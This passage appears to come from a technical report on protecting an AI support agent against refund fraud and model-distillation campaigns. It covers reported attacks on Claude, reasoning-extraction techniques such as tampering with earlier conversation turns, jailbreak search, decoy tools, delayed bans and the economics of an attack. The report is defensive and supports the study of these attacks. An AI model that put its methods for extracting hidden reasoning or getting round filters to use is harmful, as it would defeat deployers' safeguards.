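The retailer can detect slower campaigns if it keeps records for longer. An attacker who runs 20 sessions a day leaves 140 sessions in a week's records and 1,800 in 90 days, the period that Liu's graph covers. But to keep 90 days of links, the retailer has to store device, address and payment details for every customer, almost none of whom have done anything wrong.

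In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't justify keeping everything indefinitely. Scoring people by their devices and behaviour generally counts as profiling. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Sending a $60 request to an employee is unlikely to have such an effect, but closing an account that holds store credit might, so a person should review that decision.

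The retailer can delete data in stages. It might erase full device details after 30 days but keep a keyed hash with each order, so that a chargeback on day 60 can still update the device's fraud count. A hash that the retailer can match to a customer generally remains personal data under the GDPR, so it needs its own deletion date.

Some customers leave no history to link. They shop as guests, clear their cookies or ask the retailer to delete their data, and some business customers have contracts that forbid the retailer from keeping their conversations. Each of their sessions looks like a first visit, which is the hard case in the proof by Sun and colleagues. If 1,000 of the retailer's 20,000 genuine daily sessions come from such customers, a rule that blocks unfamiliar visitors would turn away 5% of its genuine traffic. The retailer can instead let these customers track orders and make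 standard returns, but route their goodwill requests to staff. If 1% of those sessions include such a request, staff would handle ten more requests on an ordinary day.

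## Campaigns to copy a model, and what reduced them

To copy a model, an attacker collects millions of its replies and trains another model on them. The deployer's rules allow these replies, because any customer might ask for a piece of code or an explanation of a proof. No single answer does any harm, but enough of them together can be used to train the copy. An attacker who wants a refund, by contrast, needs only one reply that the rules forbid.

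The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists common methods of covert distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and warns that each also has innocent uses. For example, a distiller may ask a model to grade an answer and explain the grade, but researchers do the same when they test their own systems. AI companies also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is illicit when someone does it covertly and without the developer's permission.

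### Copying small models

Research on model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers, began with much smaller models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked commercial services that returned a probability with each prediction. One common type of model, logistic regression, calculates the probability p from d input numbers:

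log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees p, so each query gives one equation in the d weights w and the constant b. To find all these unknowns, d + 1 suitable queries are enough, or 21 for a model with 20 inputs. The researchers copied four models on Amazon's and BigML's services with between 650 and about 4,000 queries each.

A detector has little time to catch such an attack. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) built PRADA, which measures the distances between an account's queries. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers, but they did not for the artificial queries used in extraction attacks. PRADA caught every attack known at the time without a false alarm. SEAT, by Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), closes accounts that send too many similar queries. It made copying a model 3.8 to 16 times as expensive for attackers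 who adapted to it. That is a modest obstacle when the original attack takes a few thousand queries and new accounts are cheap.

A large language model has billions of weights, too many to solve for this way. A distiller instead copies the model's behaviour, which takes far more answers and so gives the defender far more to observe.

### The campaigns against Claude

The best-documented campaigns targeted Anthropic's Claude models, and most of the figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

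In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

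Spread over the accounts, these totals look much less dramatic:

| Campaign, as Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 45 days to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

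Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Six exchanges a day would fit within the example retailer's limit of 11 sessions even if each were a separate session. The requests came from people with real tasks, so a detector that looks for artificial queries, as PRADA did, would have found little.

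Alibaba's requests were easier to recognise, because a program had added the same instruction to each one, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. Anthropic's February disclosure describes a similar pattern, in which variations on one harmless-looking prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, first sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the few techniques that worked in a larger attack. A low success rate is little protection against this, since even a 0.2% rate would have given the lab 24 techniques to choose from. A defender who notices such a test has a chance to find and block the working techniques before the attacker uses them at scale.

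Other organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that had begun by early July 2026 and manipulated the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in their 2026 joint advisory on distillation campaigns.

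### Finding the organisation behind the accounts

Closing accounts one at a time does little against a supplier that can replace them. One network of resellers described in Anthropic's February disclosure ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

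Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. Most of its evidence comes from outside the text of the conversations. It says that accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

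Shared resellers make attribution harder. Some accounts in the second Alibaba pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Anthropic. A program that grouped accounts by reseller could count several labs, and perhaps some ordinary customers, as one attacker.

Detection also has to be fast. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) judged from public reports that defences comparing related requests were probably finding campaigns only in hindsight. By October, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. An account working at the Alibaba campaign's peak rate could still send about 70 requests in two hours.

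### Protecting the model's reasoning

Many of these campaigns aimed to collect Claude's reasoning, the text it generates while working through a problem before it answers. A model trained on this reasoning can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. In one reported test, Anthropic trained copies on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

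Claude therefore gives users a summary of its reasoning. The model still needs the full reasoning when a conversation continues, so the API (the interface that other companies' software uses) returns it in encrypted form. The customer's software can't read it but sends it back with the next message.

Attackers found that they could change the earlier part of a conversation and get Claude to print the hidden text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the countermeasure:

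1. Claude reasons about a request, and the API returns the encrypted reasoning with the answer.
2. The customer's software sends both back with the next request, along with the instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages.
3. The API checks that everything before the reasoning is the same as when Claude produced it.
4. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have it remove the reasoning instead, and Claude then answers without it.

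On several of Anthropic's newer models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This prevents a distiller whose account has been closed from continuing to use the same reasoning in a new account.

Anthropic introduced preserved thinking in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation among new accounts. An attacker who controls an older account can avoid the check on those models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account.

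Honest developers can also trigger the error if their software shortens old messages to save space, inserts reminders or changes the available tools halfway through a task. Anthropic offers supported ways to make such changes, but developers have to adapt their code to use them. If they have the API remove the reasoning instead, Claude may generate many more tokens, which the developers pay for.

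Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that recognise attempts to extract reasoning. 许 gives their false-positive rate as below 0.1%, but a developer that handled a billion legitimate requests could still block up to a million. If the system detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to prove their identity.

### Charging for blocked requests

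An attacker can try thousands of techniques cheaply if failed attempts are free. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to 许. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits. A lab that tests 12,000 techniques now has to pay for the failures too, and may need more accounts to finish.

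The condition on false positives keeps the average cost to honest customers low. Of every 100,000 legitimate requests, at most about 100 will be both blocked and billed. But the errors probably won't be spread evenly across customers. A company that studies how models reason may trigger the classifier far more often than one that summarises invoices, and could lose money as a result.

许 reports that Anthropic also gave up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, and acknowledged that doing nothing would have been easier because the distillers were paying customers.

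### What the reported fall measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest about 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

The fall is large enough that the defences very likely had an effect. But Anthropic introduced several of them within a few weeks, so the overall figure cannot show which had the most effect. The figure also includes only the distillers that Anthropic knows about, so an attacker who learned to avoid detection would disappear from the count and make the defences look more successful than they were.

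A 90% reduction in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three campaigns from the February disclosure combined. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Distillers can also move to a model with weaker protection. Anthropic says that the Chinese lab Zhipu first tried to copy the computer security skills of Anthropic's model Fable, but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

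Javaheri and colleagues studied how much a distiller loses by getting only summaries. They point out that earlier studies tested copies immediately after distillation, whereas a serious competitor would train them further. They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to problems with checkable solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

In one experiment, a small model expanded summaries of another model's reasoning into longer explanations, and the researchers trained a copy on those explanations. This copy at first did worse than one trained on the original reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the two did essentially equally well on harder mathematics problems. The results were similar when the summaries came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

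The researchers also tested a defence that alters a model's answers to make them poor training material. Its weakest setting cut the original model's performance by 10%, already too much for most commercial services. Copies trained on the altered answers started out worse, but at low and medium settings they caught up almost completely after reinforcement learning.

These experiments tested only mathematics and used copies with no more than three billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. OpenAI got a different result in coding and defensive security, where copies trained on exact reasoning still did better than those trained on summaries after light reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI's summaries may have contained less detail, or the extra training may have been too short to eliminate the difference.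 Summaries probably slow a distiller down, but Anthropic's difference of 8.6 percentage points could shrink with further training.

O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks aimed at hidden reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer system removes reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and it checks the model's requests to tools for hidden reasoning.

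### The dispute over distillation

Critics in China reject the accusations and question the motive behind them. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian called the June accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. Alibaba had not yet responded to the newspaper's request for comment. DeepSeek faced a similar accusation over its R1 model in 2025. Javaheri and colleagues say that it was later rebutted, but that similar claims returned in 2026.

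Tian is right that distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic agrees. They disagree about who may distil whose model, and current US law does not clearly favour the developers. In a legal commentary, LawAI notes that anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, which makes it hard to call them trade secrets. It also warns that if every breach of a company's terms of service counted as theft, the concept would have no limit. LawAI considers the use of false identities and the evasion of access controls the more serious legal question.

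That distinction matters for the argument that distillers are just paying customers. Some did pay, as the revenue Anthropic gave up shows. But Anthropic says the resellers behind these campaigns used stolen cards and stolen API keys, which would mean that other people paid for that access.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped the accused labs. The US agencies call it the core of those companies' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that two of the labs in the February disclosure may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, many times the 20 billion in one training set for the open model Olmo 3. It also calls quantity a crude measure, because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the copy worse. The number of exchanges is therefore a better measure of a lab's effort than of how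 much it gained.

O'Shei objects to defences that hide a model's reasoning. Users pay for reasoning tokens, and a company that runs an agent without supervision may first notice a problem in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning could let a faulty agent run longer. This is a drawback for companies that build agents, though a support agent's customers don't need to see its reasoning.

### What a shop can use

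Few distillers would target the example retailer. With a daily limit of 33,000 output tokens per account, an attacker with 500 accounts would need more than three years to gather 20 billion tokens, and most support answers would make poor training material for a general model. But as developers protect their own services better, distillers may become more interested in support agents that run on the same models and have no limits.

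The retailer's smaller models are easier to copy. If the retailer used logistic regression with 42 inputs to score refund requests and showed customers the exact score, an attacker who controlled the inputs could work out the whole formula from 43 suitable requests. Returning only the decision makes this much slower.

Several of Anthropic's measures have cheap equivalents for a shop:

- The retailer can keep each conversation on its own server and accept only the customer's new message. If the browser sends back the whole conversation each time, an attacker can insert a promise that the agent never made.
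- It can count blocked sessions towards an account's quota, since it doesn't charge customers for support.
- When many differently worded requests fail within a few hours, staff can look for the few that succeeded and fix the weakness before the attacker repeats them.

The retailer only needs enough evidence that the accounts belong together, whereas Anthropic tries to identify the company or person behind a campaign. The retailer also doesn't face the same conflict over revenue, because every session an attacker opens costs it ten cents and brings in nothing.

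Other measures are beyond a shop's reach. Only the developer can change how the API handles a model's reasoning, and few shops see enough extraction attempts to train a good classifier. The retailer could at least test a classifier it bought on sessions known to be genuine. If the classifier raised no false alarms in about 3,000 of them, the retailer could be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

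A retailer that rents its model is also subject to the supplier's defences. If it uses Claude through the API, its software has to work with preserved thinking. Anthropic charges the account that sends a blocked request, so the retailer pays when an attacker's attempt to extract Claude's reasoning through its agent is blocked. Repeated attempts could also lead to tighter limits on the retailer's account, which all its customers share. The retailer should record which customer session caused each block and end sessions that keep causing them.

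## Responding without teaching the attacker

When a deployer blocks a request or ends a session, an automated attacker learns that the last approach went too far and can try a milder one. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, attackers who learned only whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time. The deployer can make its responses less informative, delay them or make them misleading, but each of these can hurt customers the deployer suspects by mistake.

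### Six possible responses

| Response | What the attacker learns | How soon it works | What a wrongly flagged customer suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request failed, and perhaps why | At once | No help through the agent |
| Slow down | Little, if everyone waits equally long | Gradually | A wait |
| Ask for a step-up check | The session looked risky, and a certain proof would help | At once | A minute's work, or no help if they can't pass |
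| Hand over to a person | Little, if staff also handle many ordinary requests | At once, until the queue fills up | A wait of minutes or hours |
| Silently reduce the agent's powers | Nothing until an expected refund fails to arrive | At once | Failures that nobody explains |
| Ban the account | The deployer has detected the account | At once, until the attacker switches accounts | Loss of the account and perhaps of store credit |

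The agent can safely give some reasons for a refusal. It can tell a customer that the return deadline has passed, because the date follows from the published policy and the customer's own order. It should not say that the customer's story resembles others or that the amount is just above a review threshold. In those cases, the example retailer can use one neutral sentence that tells the customer how to reach a person.

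Delaying the decision works better than slowing down each reply, which achieves little against an attacker who runs hundreds of sessions at once. If the agent answers every goodwill refund request by promising a decision by email the next day, the attacker can still try many stories in parallel but can revise them only once a day. The attackers tested by Jain and colleagues had up to 15 rounds, which would take about two weeks at that pace. The message is true, and honest customers receive the same one, so they also wait a day for a decision.

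The right response depends on how reliable the flags are. On the retailer's quiet day, only 18 of 218 flags are correct. Banning the account behind every flag would close about 200 genuine accounts, while asking for a code sent to the phone number on an existing order would take most of those customers a minute. On the day of the attack, 96% of flags are correct, but there are 4,700 of them, and staff would need about 390 hours to handle them all at five minutes each. The retailer should therefore ask for the code first and pass on to staff only the refund requests from customers who enter it.

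### Delaying a ban

The timing of a ban can reveal how a detector works. Chen and colleagues calculated how much an attacker could learn this way about their image detector, which compares each query with 50 earlier ones from the same account. The attacker wants to know which images the detector considers similar:

1. The attacker opens an account and sends 50 queries, the minimum before the detector can flag anything.
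2. The attacker sends more queries, each with a probability p of triggering the detector.
3. The attacker notes which query gets the account closed.

The information from one closure, in bits, is

[−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)] ÷ p

The attacker does best with a p of about 1/18, which yields 5.6 bits per account and takes about 68 queries. At that rate, reconstructing the detector would probably take thousands of accounts.

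The deployer can reduce the leak further by closing a flagged account only when its total number of queries reaches a power of two, such as 64 or 128. If no account makes more than 2^20 queries, about a million, there are 21 possible closing points, so each closure reveals at most log₂(21), or about 4.4 bits. But an account flagged just after its 64th query stays open until its 128th. An attacker can therefore get up to twice as many queries from each account and may need only half as many accounts. For the best attack the researchers found, that would be about 49 accounts instead of 97.

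A finer schedule, in which each closing point is 10% higher than the last, allows attackers at most 10% more queries. The same attack would still need about 88 accounts, but each closure could reveal up to 6.7 bits. The 6.7-bit figure exceeds the 5.6 bits from immediate bans only because it is an upper limit. The probing pattern described above would yield about three bits under the finer schedule and about one bit when the closing points are powers of two.

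### What delay costs when each success takes money

Any extra session in a refund attack may pay out, whereas extra queries in the image attack are worth little until the attacker finds a working image. Suppose the retailer's detector flags an account in its fifth session, but the retailer leaves it open through the eighth. At a success rate of 0.2%, the three extra sessions cost an expected 36 cents in refunds and 30 cents in running costs. If the attacker's story works 10% of the time, the expected cost of refunds alone is $18 per account, or $9,000 for 500 accounts, unless the automatic stop on refunds triggers first.

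The retailer should stop paying refunds to a flagged account immediately and delay only the visible ban. Code can hold every refund the account requests while the agent keeps promising a decision the next day. Staff can then review the held requests and close related accounts together, so the attacker can't tell which session got them caught. Each hold should expire or go to a person within a fixed time. Otherwise, a wrongly flagged customer could wait indefinitely without knowing anything was wrong.

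### False signs of success

A deployer can also lead an attacker to believe that an attack has worked. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that ordinary refusals help attack programs turn weak first attempts into stronger ones. Their defence, ProAct, starts only when the protected model refuses a request. A second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a harmless reply that looks like forbidden content, such as a meaningless string of code. A third model checks whether the reply would fool an attacker and sends it back for improvement if not.

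The researchers tested ProAct with six models, four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. In the best case, it cut the attack success rate from 94% to zero. With ProAct, the rate was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, although 18 of those were already below 5% without it. The most persistent attacker, which holds conversations of several turns, still succeeded 80% of the time in the worst case, down from 95%. Adding a filter on the model's output reduced that attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini to between 0% and 2%, but another attacker still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

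These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The attack programs stopped as soon as they registered a success, and by default the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged success for both sides. If the defender's judge mistook a reply for a successful attack, the attacker's judge was therefore likely to make the same mistake. A real attacker could use a different judge or keep going after an apparent success.

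False success is less convincing when the attacker can check the result. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protected imaginary bank accounts with instructions to a language model. An attack worked only if the model replied "access granted" and nothing else. Players could read the attacks others had made on their accounts, and within a week they used 10% of the successful ones against someone else. They reused only 1% of the near-misses, in which the reply began with the right words but continued, and 0.7% of the other failures. Players apparently judged attacks by whether they had earned money rather than by how the reply sounded.

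An attacker who wants a refund can likewise check whether the money has arrived. A false promise of a refund might delay them for a few days, but it would also delay an honest customer, who might spend the expected money or miss a deadline for disputing the charge. A customer's personal AI agent might report the refund as settled and stop pursuing it. The retailer could also be liable for the promise, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's mistake.

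ProAct reports no loss of ability on a standard test of following instructions. But that test measures how well a model carries out ordinary requests. It doesn't cover legitimate requests that the model refuses by mistake, and in a shop, the customers who make those requests are the ones false replies would harm.

### Decoys and time-wasting

Decoys are safer when an honest customer has almost no reason to trigger them. *AgentShield* tests one kind, a fake tool that the agent can see but no legitimate task requires. If the agent calls it, an attacker has probably manipulated the agent. A shop might add a tool that appears to lift the refund limit but only raises an alarm.

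*AgentShield* (2026) reports 1,728 runs, across four models, of attacks designed to avoid such traps and two other layers of defence. Some attackers knew the names of the fake tools. Among the commercial models, GPT-5-mini refused every attack and GPT-4o-mini gave in to 43, all of which the defence caught. Only those 43 attacks tested detection on the commercial models, so the true share that escapes there could still be almost 7%. On open-source models, seven attacks escaped detection. The retailer would also need to check how often an honest but insistent customer leads the agent to use a fake tool.

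Decoy orders can reveal someone who guesses order numbers. Suppose the retailer hides 1,000 invented orders among a million possible numbers. An attacker who makes 5,000 random guesses has a 99% chance of hitting at least one. If 400 honest customers a day mistype a number, they will hit a decoy about once every two or three days, so the retailer should wait for a second hit before it acts. The agent can show a decoy's details without exposing a real customer.

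*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a much larger decoy, a separate copy of a web application with fake files and database entries. The system moves a suspected attacker there if, for example, it sends its 20th request while under suspicion. If the real application is about to reveal a protected secret, the system sends the copy's answer instead. A shop should not copy the 20-request rule, because a customer with a complicated delivery problem could easily reach that number.

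Decoys can also reveal that they are fake. In one version of that system, links to the decoys included a label with the name of the attacking software. The label appeared in the records of 27 of 38 runs in one experiment and 13 of 20 in another. A second version used a neutral label that changed with each run.

Other traps only waste an attacker's time. A website can lead an unwanted crawler, a program that collects web pages, through generated pages that link only to more generated pages. This is harder to do cheaply in a conversation. *HoneyTrap* (2026) has a model give long, vague answers so that attackers think they are "on the verge of a successful jailbreak". At the retailer's prices, such a session would cost the retailer ten cents or more, while the attacker pays three. A prewritten reply would be cheaper, and a limit on sessions would cost almost nothing.

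### Turning observed attacks into a filter

A deployer can also repair the weakness quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a filter could gain from one example of each of six attack strategies. A language model generated variations on each example, and the researchers trained the filter on those variations together with harmless messages. The filter cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered versions of the strategies by a factor of more than 15. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% without the generated variations and 1.3% with up to 1,000 of them per strategy.

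The researchers warn that this approach is inadequate if a single failure can cause great harm. It suits refunds better, because the retailer loses at most $60 before it has an example to learn from.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a similar process that the security company Sangfor uses in a commercial product:

1. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
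2. Language models write about 4,000 training messages, half of them harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
3. The system checks these messages and selects a training set that includes everything the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, in about three hours.
4. It trains a new filter in about six hours and tests it on the new threat and on earlier ones before release.

The whole process took 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needed extra training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data, and staff took over.

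The harmless training messages are meant to keep the filter from treating an unfamiliar style as harmful in itself. In a role-play test, the original filter wrongly flagged 67% of harmless messages, and the retrained one flagged 1.7%. However, the system handles only single requests or one exchange at a time, so it would miss a refund story that becomes suspicious over several turns.

Even 16 hours is slow compared with a one-day attack. If the retailer recognises the campaign after four hours, the new filter arrives when only four hours remain. Until then, the holds and the automatic stop have to limit the loss, and the filter mainly protects against the next attack.

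### Overfitting to yesterday's wording

A filter overfits if it recognises the examples it has seen but misses small changes to them. The Tensor Trust data offers a rare measurement from real repairs. After players changed their defences, later attacks from the same family as the one that had beaten them succeeded 22% of the time, down from 52%. Over the same periods, those families' success against other players hardly changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu then varied how similar two texts had to be to count as the same family:

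| Attacks counted | Fall in success, relative to other players |
|---|---|
| Identical text only | 47 percentage points |
| Very similar text | 38 |
| Similar text | 25 |
| Loosely similar text | 17 |

The benefit was almost three times as large for identical text as for the loosest category of similar text. The game dates from 2023 and 2024, and the two figures come from different sets of breaches. But an attacker with a language model can produce loosely similar text with almost no effort.

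Peng and colleagues found that rules that search for exact phrases worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of their effectiveness than the trained filter when the attacks changed. In *CAITLYN* by Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), quick scripted rules caught between 3% and 48% of attacks in four test collections, with no false positives. Adding checks by a language model raised the detection rate to between 82% and 100%, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

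CAITLYN can also write new defences automatically. A language model drafts one in response to an attack, and a separate program tests it against known attacks and harmless text before release. False alarms remain a concern for customer service. In one test of full agents, CAITLYN wrongly blocked 13% to 19% of harmless conversations, partly because they resembled the attacks.

Suppose the retailer wants a rule against the broken-lamp stories, in which several accounts mentioned a refund promised by phone on a Sunday. A rule against the word "Sunday" would fail as soon as the attacker switched to Saturday, and it would catch customers whose parcels went missing on a Sunday. Requiring a matching record of the call would defeat all of these stories. The retailer can first test any new rule on the previous month's 600,000 sessions. If the rule flags 600 genuine sessions, it will affect about 20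 customers a day.

An attacker could fill attack messages with ordinary phrases to try to make an automatic repair system write a rule that blocks honest customers. Sangfor has staff confirm each threat partly to prevent this kind of poisoning. Liang and colleagues limit their system by default to ten rounds of rule-writing a day, at least an hour apart, so that a flood of attacks can't run up its costs.

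### Mistaken bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its January edition, its 2025 edition and an earlier report, *Platform Security* (2025):

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
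| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold from the previous six months, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more generously or that different people appealed. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

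Reversals came to 0.4% of bans in that period, but this is not the false-positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate customers who were wrongly banned. The figures include neither of the numbers needed to calculate that rate, and they miss anyone who was wrongly banned and never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because an attacker with thousands of disposable accounts has less reason to appeal than an honest customer, but it could be well above the 42,000 reversals.

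The retailer could misread its own appeals in the same way. If it banned the 200 genuine customers that its detector flags on an ordinary day, and only 3.5% of them appealed, it would receive seven appeals. Staff should recheck a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed, to find out how often the retailer is wrong.

A ban also shouldn't cut customers off from what they already own. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, people with a banned personal account can still log in to appeal, and those banned for breaking its usage policy can export their data. A retailer can similarly let banned customers keep access to their open orders, standard returns and store credit. If it bans them only from using the agent, a mistaken ban harms the customer far less, and an attacker still can't try another story from that account.

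If the attacker behind 500 accounts files an appeal for each one and staff spend five minutes per appeal, the reviews will take about 42 hours. The retailer can review appeals from customers with completed orders first, but it should also commit to answering guests and new customers by a deadline. Its reply should explain what the customer can do next without describing the detector.

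## What attack and defence cost each side

Session limits, account checks and refund ceilings each change a different part of an attacker's budget. The expected profit of a refund campaign is

profit = sessions × success rate × gain − sessions × cost per session − accounts × cost per account

An attacker who runs 5,000 sessions a day against the example retailer, with a success rate of 0.2% and a gain of $60 per success, takes in $600 a day. The attacker spends $150 on sessions and $250 on accounts, and keeps $200. The retailer loses the $600 and spends another $500 answering the attack sessions, for a total of $1,100.

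### Changing one figure at a time

The table shows what happens if the retailer changes one of these figures and the attacker still runs 5,000 sessions, buying more accounts where necessary. The last column gives the value at which the attacker breaks even.

| Change | Attacker's result | Retailer's loss | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 profit | $1,100 | |
| Sessions cost 6 cents instead of 3 | $50 profit | $1,100 | 7 cents |
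| Five sessions per account instead of ten | $50 loss | $1,100 | Between five and six |
| Accounts cost $1 instead of 50 cents | $50 loss | $1,100 | 90 cents |
| Refund ceiling of $30 instead of $60 | $100 loss | $800 | $40 |
| Success rate of 0.1% instead of 0.2% | $100 loss | $800 | 0.13% |

Lowering the refund ceiling or the success rate has the largest effect on the attacker's profit. Halving either one removes $300 of the attacker's income, while doubling the price of accounts adds only $250 in costs. These two reductions are also the only changes that reduce the retailer's loss if the attack goes ahead.

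The attacker might well go ahead, since an expected loss of $50 is small compared with how much the results vary by chance. An attacker who spends $650 needs 11 successes to make a profit. With ten expected, that happens on about four days in ten.

The same formula applies to people who use a support agent as a free model, if the gain is the price they would otherwise pay. Suppose the retailer's agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $20 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. An account with a daily limit of 33,000 output tokens provides 66 cents' worth a day, so an attacker who buys one for 50 cents recovers its cost on the first day. If new accounts get only five sessions in total, with at most 3,000 output tokens per session, each account can provide at most 30 cents' worth.

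### Searching first, then exploiting

These calculations understate the threat from refund attacks because they leave out what the attacker learns from a success. In a real campaign, the attacker first searches for an approach that works, probably at a loss, and then repeats it.

Suppose an attacker finds a reusable approach in one of every 500 search sessions. Each session costs eight cents, including a tenth of the price of an account, so the search costs $40 on average. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, 67% of replays succeeded. If the approach works at that rate, another 5,000 sessions would gain the attacker about $201,000 and cost $400.

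That may be too high, because one replay in those experiments could use up to 15 sessions. If every replay needed all 15, the attacker would have time for only 333 replays and would take about $13,400, which is still more than 30 times the cost.

A search is worth paying for if

chance of finding an approach per session × value of exploiting it > cost per session

With $201,000 at stake and sessions at eight cents each, the attacker can afford an average search of about 2.5 million sessions. Doubling the price of accounts raises the cost per session to 13 cents and reduces the affordable search to about 1.5 million. At 5,000 sessions a day, even the shorter search would take ten months, giving the retailer plenty of time to notice it. But an attacker who finds an approach after 500 sessions would finish searching in less than three hours.

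The total loss therefore depends mainly on what happens after the search. At a steady pace, the attacker takes $8,375 an hour until the retailer fixes the weakness or an automatic stop takes effect:

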